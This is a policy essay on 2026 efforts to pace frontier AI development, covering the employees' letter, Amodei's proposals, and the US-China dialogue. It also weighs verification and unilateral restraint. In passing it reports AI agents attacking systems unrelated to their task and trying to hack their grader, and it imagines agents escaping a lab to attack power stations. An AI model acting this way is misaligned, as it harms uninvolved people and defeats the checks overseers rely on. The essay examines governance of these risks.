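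Consent also counts for less when it depends on a mistake. In Pew's survey, 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was, although American companies had the strongest models. Some may have been thinking of robots and factories, where China does better, and a third said they weren't sure. The belief is not new. In Zhang and Dafoe's earlier survey, 53 percent of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or best in the world, while 46 percent of those asked about the United States said the same of American research. Someone who accepts a risk so that their country can catch up, when it is already ahead, has not really agreed to take that risk to stay ahead. The same was true of American voters who feared the missile gap in 1960.

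Experiments can show what changes people's moral opinions, but not whether it should. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often appeal to the "public conscience", a standard mentioned in treaties on the laws of war. Carpenter's 2013 survey found that most Americans opposed such weapons (*How not to measure the public conscience*, 2016). Horowitz then ran an experiment in which some people were told to assume that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. He defended it against Carpenter's criticism in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). They disagree partly about which answer counts as the public's conscience. If the assumptions are true, the answers people give under them may be better informed. If the assumptions are false or doubtful, those answers are only opinions about a hypothetical weapon.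 Choosing between the survey's answer and the experiment's requires evidence about the weapons, and then a moral argument about whether protecting soldiers justifies the danger to others.

Preferences also differ between countries. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules for AI. Americans had no clear preference, and people in China preferred national rules. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries whose governments have the most influence over AI development. Americans may vote to risk their own safety, but that vote does not entitle them to risk the safety of people in Brazil or South Africa.

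## The 2026 calls to slow AI development

The public has little direct say in how fast AI advances. In the summer and autumn of 2026, employees and executives of the leading AI companies, who have much more say, asked governments to help slow it down. The American and Chinese governments meanwhile agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. A country cannot protect itself from another's AI just by being careful with its own, so having a rival can be a reason to seek an agreement, although people usually cite it as a reason to go faster.

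### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a joint statement. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported 1,134 signatures, and the statement's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,171. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

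The letter called for the ability to slow AI development but did not call for a slowdown. Someone who wanted AI to advance at full speed in 2026 could have signed it so that slowing down would be possible in 2028. This probably helped attract signatures, but it also means neither the signers nor their employers promised to do anything differently.

The signers said that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Companies have cited the same pressure when loosening their safety commitments. The employees who signed cited it as a reason for somebody to relieve the pressure, which is what we would expect if they thought the pressure excused racing but did not justify it.

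John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Before the statement, a researcher at OpenAI might have wanted to slow down without knowing that researchers at Anthropic felt the same way. The public list of names let employees see who else agreed, but their employers had still not said what they would do.

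### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for an actual slowdown. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

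He thinks the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense because the models of the time, unlike today's, were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps.

| Step | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's | Each company | Anthropic has begun |
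| Common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress | Companies in democracies, with government support | A proposal for legislation, but no law |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States, other democracies and China | Talks and an incident channel, but no agreed limits |

Anthropic took the first step alone, and that step doesn't itself slow AI development. It involves evaluators who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and study how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could contribute to a slowdown mainly by making a later promise believable.

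Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. It generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, since such agreements usually hurt customers. Amodei says some forms of coordination would therefore need government support. This is a good reason for companies to delay a joint agreement, but each company can slow its own development without permission.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed Amodei's call, according to Axios. Their support was encouraging because their companies were among those that would have to slow down, but backing a call for coordination commits a company to very little until somebody proposes terms.

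### The accord and the proposed law

At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. It includes internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. All six companies accepted the accord together, so none lost ground to the others by signing. Audits and controls help a company notice problems, but it could pass every audit without slowing down.

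In November, Amodei outlined a law that would go further. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators at frontier companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalize them.

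The political communication scholar David Karpf objects that AI companies should not set the pace. A company is likely to favour a pace that suits its position, and the leader has the most to gain from keeping everyone where they are. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that society must have a say in how people use AI. A law would also give elected officials the final decision, but they would start from a draft by a company that the law would regulate. Somebody without a stake in the answer should ask why the wait is 60 to 90 days and not a year.

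The objection is strongest against a private agreement among companies and weakest against a company that slows only itself.

According to Axios, Trump adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry obtaining rules that serve its own interests. Large companies can afford evaluators more easily than start-ups can, but a rule about using much stronger models to build their successors would mainly restrict the companies that have such models, including Anthropic. Someone who shares Sacks's suspicion could also conclude that Congress should write a stricter law without the companies' help.

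### Answering with the race

Other officials appealed to the race itself. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson also invoked the race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more moderate, defending talks with China but warning that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

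Opponents' best argument is that slowing down would help China. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and have to wait 90 days with each new generation of models. If Chinese companies never wait, the lead is gone after two generations. This example overstates the loss, because American researchers could keep working during the wait without the new model's help, and Chinese companies that learn from American releases would get them later too. Still, if only one country observed a long series of waits, it would eventually lose its lead.

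Amodei answers that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". In November he added that the United States should keep its limits on chip exports while it seeks coordination with China. Anthropic similarly wrote in its May policy paper that the task is largely "to avoid squandering our advantage". Amodei's plan therefore still treats AI development as a race. He and Trump both want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about how fast it has to go.

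Keeping the race frame makes the plan easier to defend in Washington but harder in Beijing. Chinese critics reply that slowing and racing are both ways for the United States to contain China. The objection has some merit, because even an equal slowdown would not be neutral. If China is six months behind and both countries halve their speed, the technical gap stays the same, but China now needs twelve months to cross it. China would be agreeing to that longer wait while the United States still restricted its supply of chips.

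A Chinese government that cared only about catching up would refuse, while one that also feared an accident might accept but would probably want something in return. The moratorium models also suggest that a follower has more reason to keep racing than a leader does, so a plan that begins by guaranteeing the American lead leaves China as the harder party to persuade.

### What the two governments agreed in September

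In May, before the employees' letter appeared, Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi Jinping to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the dialogue should be a modest exchange of technical practices rather than an arms-control negotiation. They advised keeping export controls off the agenda and sending technical experts as well as senior officials, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled.

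Xi visited Washington in late September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements that each government then published. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange "by November 2026". China announced an "AI Dialogue" with the same purpose and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026". Both governments promised a communication channel for incidents.

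According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept using "AI". The difference could cause confusion, even if it may be only a matter of taste. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and an agreement about incidents should also cover ordinary systems.

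The channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. Suppose a swarm of AI agents escapes from an American laboratory and attacks Chinese power stations. Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered the attack. A quick warning from the US government, with technical details to help stop the agents, could prevent China from retaliating. Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe the warning, since a government that had ordered the attack might send the same message.

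But Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Rivalry seems to have helped bring China to the talks. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* writes that Beijing worries that American companies will develop powerful cyberattack tools and deny China access to them, leaving Chinese networks exposed. This worry gives Beijing a reason to support common practices on misuse and crisis communication. The same contributor also expects China to speed up its own work on AI agents, because it sees them as a chance to leap ahead. So fear of a rival can make a government more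 willing to sign an agreement but less willing to slow down.

### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said it would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

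BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Washington had tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before they met. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over chips and export controls continued after the meeting.

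Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement sounds broader than the two countries' 2024 statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or just a plan for a thousand of them. A day after Bessent's interview, the UN conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, partly because of American opposition.

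The two governments have so far agreed on measures that do not require either to give up any capability, such as sharing testing methods and answering each other's calls. Even so, they have accepted that a rival's accident could hurt them, which is a better starting point for limits than seeing danger only in a rival's success.

### Checking a slowdown

Any limits would need inspections, and a slowdown is harder to verify than a ban. Breaking a ban on very large training runs would require data centres that are hard to hide. To enforce a 90-day wait, inspectors would need to know when a company finished a model, how much stronger it was than the last one, and whether anyone was using it to build the next. They would need access to the company's internal work, as embedded evaluators have. It is hard to imagine China admitting American evaluators to DeepSeek, or the United States admitting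 Chinese ones to OpenAI.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* suggests that a body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition should have the authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. This body would work with the United Nations, which China describes as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Neutral inspectors would be easier to admit than a rival's, though they might still leak secrets.

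Inspectors would not have to catch every violation. With the payoffs of the first assurance problem above, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Suppose it puts the chance at 40 percent, and inspectors then visit the rival. They would catch a cheat half the time and would never accuse an honest state. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is holding back rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57 percent, which makes holding back the better choice.

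With these payoffs, inspectors would need to catch only slightly more than a third of cheats. But if falling behind were a disaster, worth −7 instead of 0, the state would have to be 89 percent sure that its rival was complying. Inspectors would have to catch about 92 percent of cheats to make it that sure.

The result depends heavily on how bad it would be for China to lead. The commentator Stefan Bauschard objects that Amodei asserts this danger more than he shows it. China's repression at home is good evidence that its government would misuse powerful AI, but much weaker evidence about what a lead of a few months would let that government do to other countries. Someone who overstates the harm will reject inspections that are good enough and conclude that no agreement is possible.

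### Promises that wait for each other

Most of the support for slowing down in 2026 was conditional. Companies would slow down if their competitors did, and the United States would slow down if China did. Such promises can be sincere and still change nothing. If two companies each promise to slow down once the other has started, neither will ever start, even though both are keeping their promises.

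Treaties often take effect on the same day for everyone, once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to go first. Four AI companies could likewise each sign a commitment to wait 90 days before using their next much stronger model for research, and a regulator could hold the signatures and bring the commitments into force when it had all four. A law would do this more reliably, since companies could not withdraw from it.

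A promise also has to be specific enough for others to meet its condition. "We will slow down if others do" leaves open which others must slow down, by how much, and who decides whether they have, so a company could always find some laboratory that had not slowed down. A sincere company should name its conditions in advance and help bring them about by accepting inspections and supporting laws that bind it as well as its competitors.

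### Holding back alone

Someone who believes that AI is gravely dangerous might have a duty to hold back even if no one else does, or only if others do too. Which duty they have depends partly on the danger they have in mind.

One danger comes from a company's own model. A company that thinks its next model might attack computer networks is in a similar position to a lorry driver whose brakes are failing. The driver has to stop, even if the other lorries are in no better condition, and a rival's dangerous model does not make the company's own any safer. The other danger comes from the speed of the whole industry, which one company can do little to change. Here the company is more like a driver who thinks all the traffic is moving too fast, and who may reasonably keep up with it while asking for a lower speed limit.

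The replaceability argument can still apply in the first case, but that depends on the size of the risks. Suppose a company's next model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, and three more months of safety work would halve that. If the delay lets a careless competitor gain ground and raises the risk from its models by half a percentage point, waiting still lowers the total risk, even if no other company waits. Going ahead is better only if the delay would raise the risk from other companies' models by more than one percentage point.

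I think that companies therefore have a strong duty to hold back their own dangerous models, whatever others do, and a weaker duty to slow down to help slow the industry as a whole. The weaker duty doesn't depend entirely on whether rivals also slow down, because a leading company that slows down for a while gives them better evidence of its intentions than a speech can.

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He risked little, because the United States could resume testing if the Soviet Union continued. Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. They had been negotiating for years, so the announcement was only part of the reason they signed. Countries could also detect atmospheric tests from far away, which helped.

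A leading AI company could make a similar offer. It could wait 90 days before using its next much stronger model for research and let outside evaluators confirm the wait. It could also say that it would wait again only if its main competitors did the same. The company would lose at most 90 days, and its competitors could no longer say that nobody else was willing to go first.
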